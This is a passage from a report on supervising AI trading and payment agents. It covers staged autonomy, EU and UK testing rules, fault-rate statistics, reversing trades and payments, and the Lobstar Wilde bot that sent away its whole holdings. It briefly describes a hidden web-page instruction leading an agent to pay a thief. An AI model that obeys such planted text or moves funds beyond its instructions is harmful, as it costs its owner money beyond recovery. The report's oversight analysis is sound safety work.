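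An agent with a true advantage of 2% a year, which most professional fund managers would be very happy with, would need 100 years to pass this test, and one with an advantage of 10% would need four. Even within four years, the owner would probably replace the model several times, and each replacement starts a new record.

Short tests can reveal a good deal about how an agent behaves, but very little about whether it will make money. The Elm Wealth experiment exposed the models' oversized positions, and a month of paper trading could show a customer that an agent misreads instructions or puts everything into one stock.

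The agent's returns also have to cover its costs. Robinhood offers GPT-6 Luna free until the end of the year and charges for other models by how much text they process. Its executives told Fortune that this cost will be negligible for most transactions. Optional data services cost between $5 and $30 a month, after a free first month. A $10 monthly subscription would cost a $1,700 account about 7% a year. The agent would have to beat the market by that much before the customer gained anything, and with the same σ it would take about eight years to distinguish such an advantage from luck.

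## The case for widening autonomy in stages

A few months of trading can show whether an agent follows instructions, but not whether it will make money. Supporters of the fourth view on supervision would therefore start an agent on simulated money or very small orders, have a person approve its actions, and drop the approval only once its record justifies it. They don't need to settle whether agents in general should require human approval, because they would judge each agent separately and might drop the approval after three months or never.

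Trading desks similarly start junior traders with a low limit, and managers raise it as they see more of each trader's work. Unlike a junior trader, though, an agent can change overnight if the AI company replaces the model behind it.

The Mills Review, a study of AI in retail finance that the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published in July, describes a similar progression. People gradually move from performing tasks to setting boundaries for agents, according to the law firm TLT's summary, *FCA publishes landmark Mills Review into AI and retail financial services*. *The government has a clear action plan for agentic commerce* (2026), by the payments company GoCardless, applies the review's five roles to payments. The customer first does everything (operator), then works alongside the software (collaborator), takes its recommendations (consultant), signs off what it has prepared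 (approver) and finally watches it act within agreed limits (observer). The dispute about per-trade approval concerns the last step, from approver to observer.

Most UK financial firms seem to be at an earlier stage. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that 80% of the 105 firms that answered an October survey by the Bank of England and FCA in full had deployed agents, but mostly to support human decisions.

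### How EU law stages deployment

Investment firms that trade by algorithm in the EU already have to introduce their software in steps. Under the European Commission's RTS 6, a firm must first set out how it will develop and test an algorithm. Its methods must ensure that the algorithm behaves as intended, complies with the firm's legal duties and the trading venue's rules, and doesn't contribute to disorderly trading. The algorithm must also keep working in stressed markets, and the firm must be able to switch it off in those conditions if necessary.

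The firm must run most of these tests outside its live trading environment. An agent that acts by calling tools from a list needs a test server whose order tool returns only simulated results. If someone leaves the live order tool on the list, the model may call it. The firm can use a test environment from a trading venue or a software supplier, but it remains responsible for the testing.

Conformance testing then checks that the algorithm interacts as intended with the venue's matching logic (the rules that pair buyers with sellers) and processes the venue's data correctly. Suppose the venue reports that 12 of 20 Acme shares have been bought so far. An agent that takes this for a failed order and sends another order for 20 could end up with 40 shares. A conformance test could catch that mistake, but it wouldn't catch an agent that buys shares in the wrong company without any technical error.

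The third step is controlled deployment. Before the algorithm goes live, the firm sets limits on the number of securities it trades, the price, value and number of its orders, its positions, and the number of venues it uses. The regulation's preamble calls for "cautious" limits and closer monitoring, even if the algorithm has worked well on another venue. A firm might start an agent on three stocks at one exchange, with at most ten $500 orders a day.

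Under RTS 6, a firm's limits on market and credit risk also depend partly on how long it has traded by algorithm and how much it relies on outside suppliers. A firm that is new to algorithmic trading and uses a supplier's model should presumably take less risk than an experienced firm with its own software.

These rules only partly support the staged view, because they stage the limits but leave approval to the firm. The article on controlled deployment doesn't specify how long the first limits must last or what record would justify higher ones. But the testing rules do become stricter with less human involvement. A firm is exempt from them while its staff execute all the agent's orders by hand, and loses that exemption once it lets the agent send orders. The FCA Handbook's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) contains a UK version of the testing chapter.

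### When a firm has to test again

A firm must repeat its tests after a material change, which ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) defines as any modification that may alter an algorithm's behaviour, risk profile or compliance. ESMA says a firm should consider retesting after changes such as retraining a machine-learning component or replacing an outside supplier. A firm that switches its agent from Claude to a GPT model has therefore probably made a material change, even if its own code and instructions stay the same.

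ESMA's list also includes new securities, venues or asset classes, and new thresholds in the risk controls. A firm makes these changes when it gives an agent more freedom. Each new stage may therefore be a reason to test again, and the firm can't assume its first tests cover every later stage.

Small changes can add up too. Suppose a firm defines a dip as a fall of 2% and lowers the threshold by a tenth of a percentage point every week. No single change looks important, but after ten weeks the agent buys after a fall of only 1%, which happens far more often. ESMA expects firms to manage the risk that many small recalibrations add up to an untested material change. A firm can do this by comparing each new version of the agent with the last fully tested one instead of with last week's.

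Deloitte's report *Mind the Gaps* concludes that testing has become a continuous task, and that many traditional testing frameworks can't easily handle gradual change in adaptive models. The first conclusion goes a little further than ESMA, which ties the duty to retest to material changes. But continuous testing may be the only kind that works for an agent that keeps notes on its earlier trades, because its behaviour can drift without anyone changing the model or the instruction.

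Firms must record what each material change was, when they made it, and who made and approved it. A firm that rents a model can do this only if the supplier announces its updates. It is safer to rent a fixed version, if the supplier offers one, and choose when to upgrade.

### Supervised trials in the UK

In the FCA's AI Live Testing scheme, firms try out AI in real markets with the regulator's support and oversight. The FCA planned two groups of about five to ten firms each (FCA, 2025), and the first started in October 2025. *AI Live Testing* (Towers, 2026) explains that the scheme is for firms with a mature prototype they intend to launch soon. These firms go through a discovery phase, a check of their testing framework and then tests of the system itself.

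Towers, who heads the FCA's data science unit, adds that the scheme examines the whole system, including the human's role and the controls on inputs and outputs. That is the right choice for trading agents, because testing the model alone would miss the influence of the lists and settings around it, an influence that Barton and colleagues observed in crypto trading.

Eight firms, including Barclays, UBS and GoCardless, began testing in the second group in April. FCA (2026) lists their uses of AI, which include agent-led payments, support for people making investments, and checks for money laundering. None of the listed uses involves an agent placing securities orders, so the scheme offers only indirect evidence about trading.

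GoCardless' *Five lessons from testing agentic payments with the FCA* (2026) describes an agent that discusses a donation with a supporter of the food bank charity Trussell and sets up a Direct Debit, a standing permission to collect agreed payments. The supporter then confirms the payment in a checkout inside the chat. The service went live in September. GoCardless found that it couldn't script the conversation because the agent didn't respond the same way every time, so it refined the design while real payments went through. It also found that current payment rules don't settle who is responsible when an agent makes a mistake.

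The trial shows that a firm can run an agent with real customers while a person still approves each arrangement, but not when that approval becomes unnecessary. GoCardless sells the service it tested, and its account of the trial doesn't give the number of payments or errors.

The FCA will publish its own evaluation in the first quarter of 2027. Meanwhile, its *AI in financial services* (2026) gives examples of good and poor practice, drawn partly from the trials. National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026) reports that some firms had no formal process to test, challenge and approve their uses of AI. Others had deployed AI before arranging its governance, which left staff with no clear route for raising problems. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) adds that some did not adapt their monitoring as their systems changed. Such a firm could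 widen an agent's autonomy based on checks designed for an earlier version.

The FCA hasn't made new rules for AI agents. But it expects firms to show that they understand how autonomous their systems are, according to The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*. Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026), a legal commentary, predicts that the regulator will expect more of firms as their models become more autonomous.

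### A pilot in five steps

Neither ESMA nor the FCA prescribes a schedule for a trading agent. The example below is for an agent that buys from a list of large stocks when their prices dip and places about 20 orders a day.

Before the first trade, whoever runs the pilot needs to write down what counts as a fault, because an owner who likes the agent will be tempted to excuse its mistakes later. A fault is an order that the instruction doesn't permit, such as one for the wrong stock or the wrong amount, a duplicate, or a purchase made before the price has fallen far enough. Such an order still counts if a reviewer refuses it or a hard block stops it, even though it did no harm. Losing money on a trade doesn't count, since good decisions often lose money.

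| Step | What the agent can do | Advance when | Fall back when |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Historical replay | Trade on recorded prices and news, with no connection to the market | 1,000 decisions, including some from very bad days, contain no fault | A fault appears: correct the cause and repeat the replay |
| 2. Paper trading | Trade at live prices with simulated money | 300 orders over at least a month contain no fault | A fault appears: return to step 1 |
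| 3. Small live orders with approval | Propose orders of up to $50 | 300 orders contain no fault, and the reviewer catches nearly all planted errors | A fault appears: return to step 2, or to step 1 if the agent misread the instruction |
| 4. Small live orders without approval | Send orders of up to $50 | The live record reaches 600 orders with no fault | A fault appears, losses reach a preset amount, or the market moves more than it did during the pilot: return to step 3 |
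| 5. Higher limits | Send orders of up to $100, then $200, and so on | The faultless live record doubles again, and trading costs stay as expected | Costs rise unexpectedly: restore the previous limit. A fault appears: return to step 3 |

The firm can easily replay the same day several times to see how much the agent's choices vary. But the model's training data may include how the stocks did afterwards, so recent days make a fairer test. Paper trading removes that problem and reveals faults in the connection, such as prices that arrive late. It can still overstate the agent's performance, because a simulator may assume that an order to buy at $49 succeeds whenever the price touches $49, while in a real market other buyers may be ahead in the queue.

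The third step tests the reviewer as well as the agent. A firm can add deliberately wrong orders to the approval queue, block them from reaching the market, and count how many the reviewer rejects. If the reviewer misses many, the agent's clean record is weaker evidence of its reliability than it seems.

From the third step to the fourth, the firm removes only the approval requirement and keeps the $50 limit. If it also raised the limit then, the first unreviewed mistake could be expensive.

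The firm should return the agent to an earlier step automatically but require a person to authorise each advance, because an undeserved advance can lose money, while an unnecessary return causes some delay. The agent must not be able to edit the record or the limits.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose the agent has placed n orders without a fault, and let p be the true chance of a fault in each order. If the orders are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the fault rate is the value of p at which a clean record would have had a chance of only 5%:

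**(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n**

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. After 300 clean orders, the upper bound on the fault rate is 3/300, or 1%. At 20 orders a day, the agent places 100 in a five-day week, so three weeks without a fault don't rule out an average of one fault a week. The true rate may be far lower, but it takes 3,000 clean orders, or about seven months, to bring the bound down to 0.1%.

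An investor who trades twice a month would need more than 12 years to collect 300 orders. That investor can't realistically use the agent's live record to justify dropping approval, but has little reason to drop it anyway, since approving two orders a month takes less than a minute.

The bound is often too low. Orders aren't independent if several follow from the same decision. If the agent placed its 300 orders in 30 batches of ten, and each batch reflected one reading of the market, the record is closer to 30 observations and the upper bound is nearly 10%. Unnoticed faults have the same effect. If reviewers catch only half of all faults, a record of 300 orders with no known fault is consistent with a fault rate of up to 2%, or two faults a week.

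Restarting the count after every fault can also let an agent pass the test without improving. An agent with a true fault rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of completing 300 orders without a fault. If its owner restarts the count after every fault, it will pass after about 1,940 orders on average, which takes less than five months. The owner should reset the count only after finding and correcting the cause, and should otherwise count the whole record. With one fault in the record, the same 1% bound requires about 475 orders instead of 300.

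A fault rate also doesn't show how much each fault costs. If the agent buys shares without borrowing, one faulty order can lose at most its full value. Let k be the number of orders a week and B the average weekly loss from faults that the customer can accept. The largest order M that the record supports is then

**M = B × n / (3k)**

If a customer accepts an average loss of $50 a week and the agent places 100 orders a week, 300 clean orders support a limit of $50 per order, and 3,000 support $500. The limit in the fifth step therefore doubles only when the clean record doubles. The formula is cautious, because few faulty orders lose their full value. But B, the accepted weekly loss, is an average, and a repeated fault will cost more, so the agent still needs a cap on its total losses.

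The formula is the best argument for widening autonomy in stages. A short clean record is weak evidence, but it can be enough for small orders. Requiring approval for every order until an agent is proven safe for $10,000 orders would mean approving $50 orders for years.

### Crises, large orders and new models

A pilot will probably not include a crisis. Since 2000, the US market has moved by more than 9% in a day only in October 2008, March 2020 and April 2025, so a three-month pilot started at a random time would have had about a 3% chance of including such a day. The 3/n bound applies only to conditions like those in the record. For example, an agent that buys dips sensibly in a calm market might keep buying throughout a crash.

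RTS 6 requires stress tests in which a firm's systems must handle twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months. These tests show whether the systems can handle the load, but reveal little about an agent's decisions. Replaying an old crash is more useful, although a model trained on text about March 2020 may trade on the recovery that followed. To reduce this risk, the firm can change the names and dates, or invent a crash in which prices fall by 12% and the broker's server starts returning errors.

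A stronger reply is to make the agent's autonomy conditional. If the market never moved by more than 2.5% in a day during the pilot, the agent can lose its permission to trade alone as soon as a move exceeds that limit. The customer would then have to approve orders on the most hectic days, and might not be available. That is acceptable for purchases, which can usually wait. For sales that limit a loss, the customer should already have ordinary stop orders in place.

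Small orders also hide how much the agent's larger orders would move prices. Suppose sellers offer 500 Acme shares at $49.00, another 700 at $49.05 and 800 at $49.12. An order for 20 shares fills at $49.00. An order for 2,000 uses up all of these offers, at an average price of almost $49.07. Several weeks of 20-share orders would not reveal this effect. After a large order, the agent could mistake the price rise it has caused for a sign of demand and buy more.

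The effect of order size on price hardly matters for most retail customers, since even their largest orders are small compared with trading in a big company's shares. A fund can raise the agent's order size limit gradually, compare the price it pays with the price when the agent made its decision, and stop raising the limit when the gap widens. This works less well in thinly traded shares, where doubling the order size even once can move the price sharply.

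Model updates are the hardest problem, because the bound describes the model that placed the orders. A firm can give the old and new versions the same recorded situations and compare their choices, but it also needs to know how often the old version changes its own choice when shown the same situation again. Claude Fable 5 changed its trade in 35% of cases when Barton and colleagues showed it the same situation repeatedly. If the two versions differ about as often as the old one differs from itself, the firm has some reason to keep part of the earlier evidence. If they differ much more often, the agent should go back to paper trading.

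This comparison can't fully replace a live record, since the two versions may differ in situations that the firm didn't test. A cautious firm would restart the count with each new model. If it changes models every six months, an agent that places 20 orders a day will never have a record much longer than 2,500 orders. Even with no faults, the customer who accepts an average loss of $50 a week could never raise the limit much above $400 per order.

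## Can a bad trade or payment be undone?

Faulty orders seldom lose their full value, because the customer can usually get some of the money back. People use the word "reversal" for four different ways of doing that:

- **Cancelling an unfilled order.** Nobody has traded yet, so the customer loses nothing.
- **Cancelling a completed trade.** An exchange or regulator declares the trade void, and neither side owes the other anything.
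- **Trading back out.** The customer sells what the agent bought, at whatever price the market now offers.
- **Recovering money afterwards.** The trade or payment stands, and the customer claims a refund or compensation from a bank, broker, merchant or recipient.

A customer can cancel a waiting order or sell unwanted shares without anyone's permission. But a market order for a large company's shares usually fills in less than a second, so there is rarely time to cancel it. Trading venues also have kill functions, but the UK copy of the EU's venue rules, in the FCA's handbook, specifies that these cancel only unexecuted orders. After an order fills, the customer has to make an opposite trade or persuade someone else to act.

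### When a US exchange cancels a trade

US exchanges can void a trade that is clearly erroneous, meaning an executed trade with an obvious error. In practice the error has to be in the price. Nasdaq's *Clearly Erroneous Filing* compares the trade with a reference price, normally the last sale before it, and sets these thresholds:

| Reference price | Difference required in regular hours | Difference required before and after regular hours |
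|---|---|---|
| Up to $25 | 10% | 20% |
| Above $25, up to $50 | 5% | 10% |
| Above $50 | 3% | 6% |

If Acme last sold for $49 and an agent buys it in the evening session, the trade qualifies only if the price is at least $53.90.

The thresholds for regular hours now apply to very few trades. Most listed stocks come under a plan called Limit Up-Limit Down, which prevents trades outside a price band that moves with the market. Nasdaq argued in a 2022 filing that the bands already give similar protection, so it narrowed its reviews. An exchange can now review a regular-hours trade in a covered stock only in special cases, such as when the bands were unavailable, a technical fault let the trade through outside them, or the trade took place after the stock's main exchange had halted trading.

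Only a member firm of the exchange can request a review, so a retail customer can't apply directly. The firm normally has to file within 30 minutes of the trade. If an agent buys at 5:15 p.m. and the customer reads the notification at 5:50, the deadline has passed. A Nasdaq official usually decides within 30 minutes of receiving the request, and no later than the start of the next day's regular session.

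FINRA's *11892. Clearly Erroneous Transactions in Exchange-Listed Securities* sets the same thresholds for trades outside exchanges, such as retail orders that a market maker fills from its own inventory. A FINRA officer decides whether to cancel a trade, mostly on their own initiative and generally within 30 minutes of learning about it. If exchanges have already cancelled trades at about the same price and time, FINRA generally follows them.

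### What EU venues can cancel

EU law gives trading venues a broader power but sets no common thresholds or deadlines. Article 48 of MiFID II, as ESMA reproduces it, requires a regulated market to reject orders that exceed preset price and volume limits or are clearly erroneous. The market must also be able to cancel, vary or correct any transaction "in exceptional cases".

According to ESMA's *Under which circumstances a trading venue may cancel, vary or correct* (2017), venues that allow algorithmic trading must be able to cancel trades if their own trading system, or their mechanism for managing volatility, malfunctions in disorderly conditions. A venue's rulebook can add other exceptional situations if the rules are transparent and treat members equally. An agent that misreads "buy the dips" doesn't cause a malfunction at the venue, so its owner would need to find a rulebook provision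 that covers the mistake. Article 48 gives the venue the power to cancel trades but doesn't entitle the customer to a cancellation.

### The cancellations of 2010 and 2012

In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within about 20 minutes. Some shares worth $40 sold for a penny. After the close, the exchanges agreed to cancel trades made between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m. at prices at least 60% away from the last trade at or before 2:40. Schapiro (2010), then chair of the SEC, gave an early count of 286 affected securities in *Testimony Concerning the Severe Market Disruption on May 6, 2010*. The SEC's later report found more than 20,000 trades beyond the 60% threshold, in over 300 securities.

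The exchanges cancelled only the most extreme trades of the flash crash. A customer whose shares traded at $40 at 2:40 got them back if they had sold at $16, a drop of 60%, but not if they had sold at $17. Procter & Gamble fell by about 37% at its lowest point, so even a sale at that price stood. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, more than 98% of the roughly 2 billion shares that changed hands in those 20 minutes traded within 10% of their earlier prices. Up to 40 million shares could therefore have traded more than 10% away from their earlier prices.

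Cancelling more trades would have hurt people who had made no mistake. Suppose a trader bought 100 shares at $17 and resold them at $38 an hour later. If the exchange voided the purchase but not the sale, the trader would owe 100 shares and have to buy them at the recovered price.

Schapiro thought human involvement would probably have stopped orders from executing at absurd prices. But some of those sales came from stop-loss orders, which turn into market orders once the price triggers them. Approving such an order when it was placed wouldn't have helped. A stop-limit order would have helped because it also sets a minimum price, though it may not sell at all.

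On 1 August 2012, faulty software at Knight Capital sent many unintended orders. The New York Stock Exchange found irregular trading in 140 stocks but cancelled trades in only six, according to City A.M.'s *Technical glitch forces NYSE to cancel trades*. One was Wizzard Software, which rose to $14.76 after closing at $3.50 the day before. Even in these six stocks, the exchange cancelled only trades made between 9:30 and 10:15 a.m. at prices at least 30% above or below the opening price (a lower threshold than in 2010), according to an exchange notice quoted by NPR.

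Knight had to sell the rest of what it had bought by accident and lost $440 million, as Popper (2012) reported in the New York Times. Its mistake was public knowledge the same day, but most of its trades couldn't be cancelled because their prices were too close to normal.

### Ten shares that become a thousand

Suppose a customer with $100,000 in cash tells an agent to buy 10 shares of a company that trades at $100. The agent buys 1,000 at that price. The customer notices and sells the 990 surplus shares, but the price has meanwhile fallen by 2%, to $98. The loss on the surplus is

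**990 × ($100 − $98) = $1,980**

This is almost twice the $1,000 that the customer meant to invest.

The customer paid the market price, so the clearly erroneous rules provide no relief. The difference from the reference price is zero even with a hundredfold error in quantity. Nasdaq's form includes a field for the number of shares, but the test doesn't compare that number with the number the buyer wanted.

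This is reasonable because the seller received a fair price and had no way to know that the buyer wanted only 10 shares. If buyers could cancel because of a mistaken quantity, they would have a reason to claim a mistake whenever the price fell and keep quiet when it rose.

The price could also have risen by 2%, and the customer would have made $1,980. The predictable cost of selling the surplus shares is much smaller. A two-cent gap between the buying and selling price would cost $19.80 on 990 shares, plus any fees and any effect that such a large order has on the price. The rest of the gain or loss depends on luck and on how long the customer takes to notice. If the stock typically moves by 2% in a trading session, the surplus would typically gain or lose about $220 in five minutes, $780 in an hour and $1,980 in a full session. A customer who reads notifications promptly can therefore avoid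 most of the risk without approving the order first.

This works less well for securities with a wide gap between buying and selling prices. If an agent buys the wrong option at $1.20 and the highest bid is $1.00, the customer loses a sixth of the money even if they sell immediately. A mistake just before the market closes can also leave the customer exposed to overnight news.

### What settlement changes

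US trades have settled after one business day since 28 May 2024, according to the SEC's *New “T+1” Settlement Cycle*. The EU still allows two, but *Regulation (EU) 2025/2075* will shorten this to one from 11 October 2027 for most trades on trading venues, with exceptions for privately negotiated trades and some securities lending.

An order binds the customer once it is filled, and firms use the time before settlement to confirm the details and deliver the shares and money. A shorter settlement cycle mainly gives brokers less time to correct their own records, such as a trade booked to the wrong account. Settlement is still a deadline for some cancellations. FINRA can void trades made over several days if they all relied on the same fundamentally wrong information about a company's securities, but not after the trades reach their settlement date.

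In the EU, transfers are legally hard to undo once they settle. Under *Directive 98/26/EC* (1998), neither a participant in a settlement system nor a third party can revoke a transfer order after the moment set by the system's rules. ESMA's *Article 39 Settlement finality* sets out each securities settlement system's duty to define that moment. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation on settlement finality* (2025) would replace the directive.

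The law protects finality because each transfer affects others. Firms often settle only the difference between what they owe and what others owe them, which is called netting. If a broker's customers buy 1,000 shares and sell 990 for settlement on the same day, the broker may receive just 10. If someone could later revoke the 1,000-share purchase, the broker would owe 990 shares that it never received.

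The directive's preamble preserves claims for recovery or restitution, for example after fraud or a technical error, provided they don't unwind the netting or revoke the transfer. A customer whose broker's software caused the surplus purchase could therefore claim the $1,980 while the trade stood. In the United States, customers can usually take such a claim to FINRA's arbitration service. They would have to show that the broker was at fault, which is hard if the agent made the mistake and the contract makes the customer bear the risk of the agent's decisions.

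### Card payments and returns

Unlike a trade, a payment usually can't be reversed in a market. If an agent sends €400 to the wrong person, the customer needs a refund, and the chance of getting one depends on the payment method.

Credit cards offer the most protection. US law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50. It also lets cardholders dispute billing errors, such as a wrong amount or goods that never arrived, if they write to the card issuer within 60 days of the first statement that shows the error. The card networks also run their own process, called a chargeback, in which the cardholder's bank takes the money back from the merchant's bank unless the merchant can justify the charge.

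These protections mostly cover mistakes and fraud by others. If an agent orders 12 printers instead of one and the merchant delivers 12, the merchant has filled the order correctly, and the customer depends on the shop's returns policy. Consumers in the EU can also withdraw from most online purchases within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason. Exceptions include custom-made goods, hotel bookings for specific dates, and financial services whose price depends on market movements, so a customer can't return shares this way.

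A virtual card with a spending limit, like Robinhood's, caps the loss before any dispute begins. If the limit is $200 and the printers cost $150 each, the payment for 12 fails. But the agent could still spend $200 on a non-refundable train ticket for the wrong day.

### Bank transfers and crypto

PSD2, the EU's main law on payment services, requires a bank to refund an unauthorised transfer by the end of the next business day after learning of it, unless the bank has reasonable grounds to suspect the customer of fraud. The customer must report the transfer without undue delay and within 13 months. They may have to bear the first €50 if someone used lost or stolen credentials, and the whole loss if they were grossly negligent.

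Regulation E, the US rule on electronic transfers from consumers' accounts, limits a consumer's loss to $50 if they report a lost or stolen card or access code within two business days of discovering the loss. The limit rises to $500 if they take longer, and consumers who ignore a statement for more than 60 days can lose more. The rule doesn't cover transfers made mainly to buy or sell regulated securities, so it wouldn't help with the 990 shares.

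Neither law gives customers a general right to take back a transfer they authorised. An important exception is that payers can normally reclaim an authorised direct debit in euros within eight weeks.

Instant transfers leave almost no time to stop a mistake. In the euro area they reach the recipient within ten seconds, at any hour. The sender's bank must first compare the recipient's name with the account number and warn of a mismatch. This check can catch a payment to the wrong account, but not a wrong amount, such as €4,000 instead of €40. Payments on FedNow, the US Federal Reserve's instant system, are final too. The sender's bank can ask for the money back, but the recipient doesn't have to agree.

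A crypto transfer doesn't go through a bank. Once the network confirms it, the sender can recover the money only if whoever controls the receiving wallet sends it back. The issuers of some stablecoins (tokens tied to a currency such as the dollar) can freeze tokens in a wallet, and an exchange can freeze a customer's account. Freezing may help the police, but it doesn't by itself return the money to the sender.

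### When the customer gave the agent access

The right to a refund depends on whether the payment was authorised. Under Regulation E, a transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the customer initiates it without actual authority and the customer gets no benefit from it. But the definition excludes transfers by anyone the customer gave a means of access, such as a card or password, until the customer tells the bank that this person may no longer make transfers. Until then, according to the rule's official commentary, the customer is fully liable even if that person, such as a relative or co-worker, goes beyond what the customer allowed.

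A customer who gives an agent their bank login is in a similar position. Arguing that software isn't a "person" under the rule probably wouldn't help, because the bank could answer that the customer initiated the transfer with a tool. A customer who no longer trusts the agent should tell the bank as well as disconnecting the agent in the AI application, because disconnecting alone may not count as notice.

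US law on credit cards uses a similar test that includes apparent authority, meaning authority that a merchant could reasonably infer. In *Martin v. American Express*, an Alabama appeals court ruled in 1978 against a cardholder who had lent his card to a business associate and told him to spend no more than $500. The associate charged about $5,300. The court decided that this wasn't unauthorised use, so the $50 cap didn't apply. An agent told in a prompt to spend no more than $500 could leave its owner in the same position, so a limit that the card issuer enforces is safer.

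EU customers have a better argument. Under PSD2, authorisation depends on whether the payer consented to the transaction, and someone who agreed to pay €40 hasn't obviously agreed to pay €400. The bank can't necessarily prove authorisation just by showing that someone used the right credentials. But it could argue that the customer gave the agent authority to act for them, or was grossly negligent in handing over the login. The outcome would depend on the contract and national law. GoCardless found the same uncertainty in the UK when it tested payments by an agent.

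EU law also makes it harder for an agent to pay without the customer. When a customer starts an electronic payment, the bank must usually check two independent factors, such as a password and a phone. For online payments, the bank must link this check to the specific amount and recipient. In effect, the customer approves most new payments individually, which EU securities law doesn't require for trades. Banks can skip the check for some payments, including many of €30 or less, payments to recipients the customer has marked as trusted, and repeated payments of the same amount to the same recipient.

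The hardest case is when a third party manipulates the agent. Suppose a web page contains hidden instructions to pay a thief, and the agent follows them. Regulation E protects customers if a thief obtains their card or password through fraud, but this thief never had either. It is unclear whether the thief or the customer's agent initiated the transfer.

Better records could settle some disputes about what the customer wanted. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, introduced in September 2025, uses digitally signed "mandates". A customer can sign for a particular basket of goods, or sign conditions in advance, such as a maximum price. If an agent then spends €400 under a €40 mandate, the record shows that the agent exceeded its instructions, but it doesn't determine whether the customer, the bank, the merchant or the AI company bears the loss.

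### The Lobstar Wilde transfer

The crypto-trading bot Lobstar Wilde sent a stranger its entire holdings, and its case shows how little anyone can do after such a transfer. According to ForkLog, the bot's creator, Nik Pash, gave it $50,000 in the cryptocurrency SOL on 20 February 2026 and told it to turn that into $1 million. Strangers then created a token with the bot's name, and the bot received 5% of the supply.

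On 22 February, a user on X asked the bot for money, reportedly 4 SOL, to treat his uncle's tetanus. The bot posted that it had tried to send four dollars and had "accidentally sent him my entire holdings". SolanaFloor puts the intended tip at $300 to $320. Both figures probably come from the request for 4 SOL.

Accounts of the transfer's value also differ. The OECD's AI incident database entry, *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026), and SolanaFloor both give $441,000. The bot's own post gives a quarter of a million dollars, and Sikder's *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet* (2026) gives about $250,000. Sikder also describes the transfer as 1,000 times the intended number of tokens.

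The number of tokens, 52 to 53 million, is much less disputed than their dollar value. The dollar figures multiply that number by the new token's rapidly changing price, and nobody could have sold so many at that price. The recipient sold them within about 15 minutes for around $40,000, according to SolanaFloor. That is the best estimate of what the holding would have fetched that day, although the price later rose. The bot had received the tokens as a gift, so the transfer didn't cost Pash the $50,000 he had put in.

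The cause is uncertain. The OECD's entry, whose summary is AI-generated, attributes the transfer to a misinterpreted request. The Bitcoin Street Journal's *AI agent Lobstar Wilde accidentally gifts $441K in memecoins to user* (2026) reports that a session crash erased the existing balance from the bot's memory, so it mistook all its tokens for a recent purchase. This would explain why it sent its entire balance, since a misplaced decimal point would have produced that exact amount only by coincidence. Some people on X suspected a publicity stunt.

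In any of these cases, only the recipient could have returned the tokens, and he had sold them within 15 minutes. A person who saw a request to send the bot's entire holding would probably have refused it. A $500 limit on each transfer, enforced outside the bot, would also have stopped this one.

### Where irreversibility justifies approval

How much irreversibility matters depends on how much the customer can't recover, which is L in the formula for the value of approval. A filled order for a large company's shares is legally final, but L is usually small because the customer can sell the shares. A crypto transfer to a stranger is also final, and L is the whole amount.

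| Transaction | What the customer can do after a mistake | Likely permanent loss | Safeguard this supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting limit order | Cancel it | None | Notification |
| Heavily traded share | Sell it | Price change and trading costs | Cap on order size, prompt notification |
| Thinly traded share or option | Sell it, often at a much worse price | Possibly a large part of the order | Approval |
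| Refundable card purchase | Return the goods | Postage and time | Card limit |
| Non-refundable card purchase | Dispute it only if the merchant or a thief is at fault | Up to the full price | Approval above a small amount |
| Transfer to a regular payee | Ask for the money back | Often small | Cap on each payment |
| Instant transfer to a new payee | Ask the recipient, through the bank | Up to the full amount | Approval |
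| Crypto transfer to someone else's wallet | Ask the recipient, if the customer can find them | Up to the full amount | Approval and a hard cap |

Waiting for human approval also does less harm with most payments than with trades, because the price rarely changes in the meantime. A €400 bill is still €400 after 20 minutes, and most bills aren't due for days. The exceptions are purchases with changing prices or limited stock, such as flights and concert tickets.

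For payments that can wait, a delay can replace some approvals. A bank could hold an agent's first payment to any new recipient for 12 hours and notify the customer immediately. Unless the customer cancelled it in that time, the payment would go through and become final. This protects customers who read their notifications, but a customer who is ill or on a long flight could still lose the money. Requiring the customer's explicit approval is safer for large payments to strangers.

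Human approval of every trade is harder to justify for heavily traded shares. A cap of $2,000 per order would have stopped the purchase of 1,000 shares at $100 each without human review. Review is more useful when an order is within the limits but the asset would be hard to resell, or when a payment has a plausible amount but the wrong recipient. Even then, it prevents a loss only if the reviewer notices the problem.

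## Do human approvers catch the errors that matter?

In the formula for the value of approval, c is the chance that a reviewer catches a bad order, and the earlier example assumed c was one half. No published study seems to have measured c for real orders from AI agents. The closest evidence comes from one operator's record of decisions about a trading agent, some well-documented mistakes at a large bank, and experiments in which people approved an agent's commands, messages and purchases.

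### One operator and a trading agent

Zhang (2026), in *AllPath*, describes a personal trading agent that has been paper trading since August. The agent keeps each strategy in a file containing an investment argument and rules such as "sell all Nvidia shares if the price falls below $170". Ordinary code compares the rules with market prices every 15 to 60 minutes. Each night the agent reviews the day and can propose changes to the argument and the rules, but not to its own authority to trade. Most of Zhang's decisions were therefore about changes of strategy, not orders.

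From 11 to 27 August, every change proposed in the nightly review needed Zhang's approval. Zhang approved four of the six proposals and rejected two, both of which had passed every check in the code. In both rejected proposals, a chip maker's shares had risen above the prices at which the strategy would buy, and the agent proposed buying near the current price. Zhang thought the semiconductor business moves in cycles and preferred to wait for the share price to fall.

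The vetoes reflected a view of the market that no automatic check included. But Zhang doesn't report the account's returns, and if the shares kept rising, the vetoes cost money. They show that a reviewer can disagree with an agent, but not that the reviewer caught an error. The agent caught the clearest error in this period. Some rules in the Nvidia strategy were supposed to stop buying once the stock reached a set percentage of the account, such as 12%, but the software read "12" as 1,200%, so the limit never applied. Zhang approved the correction.

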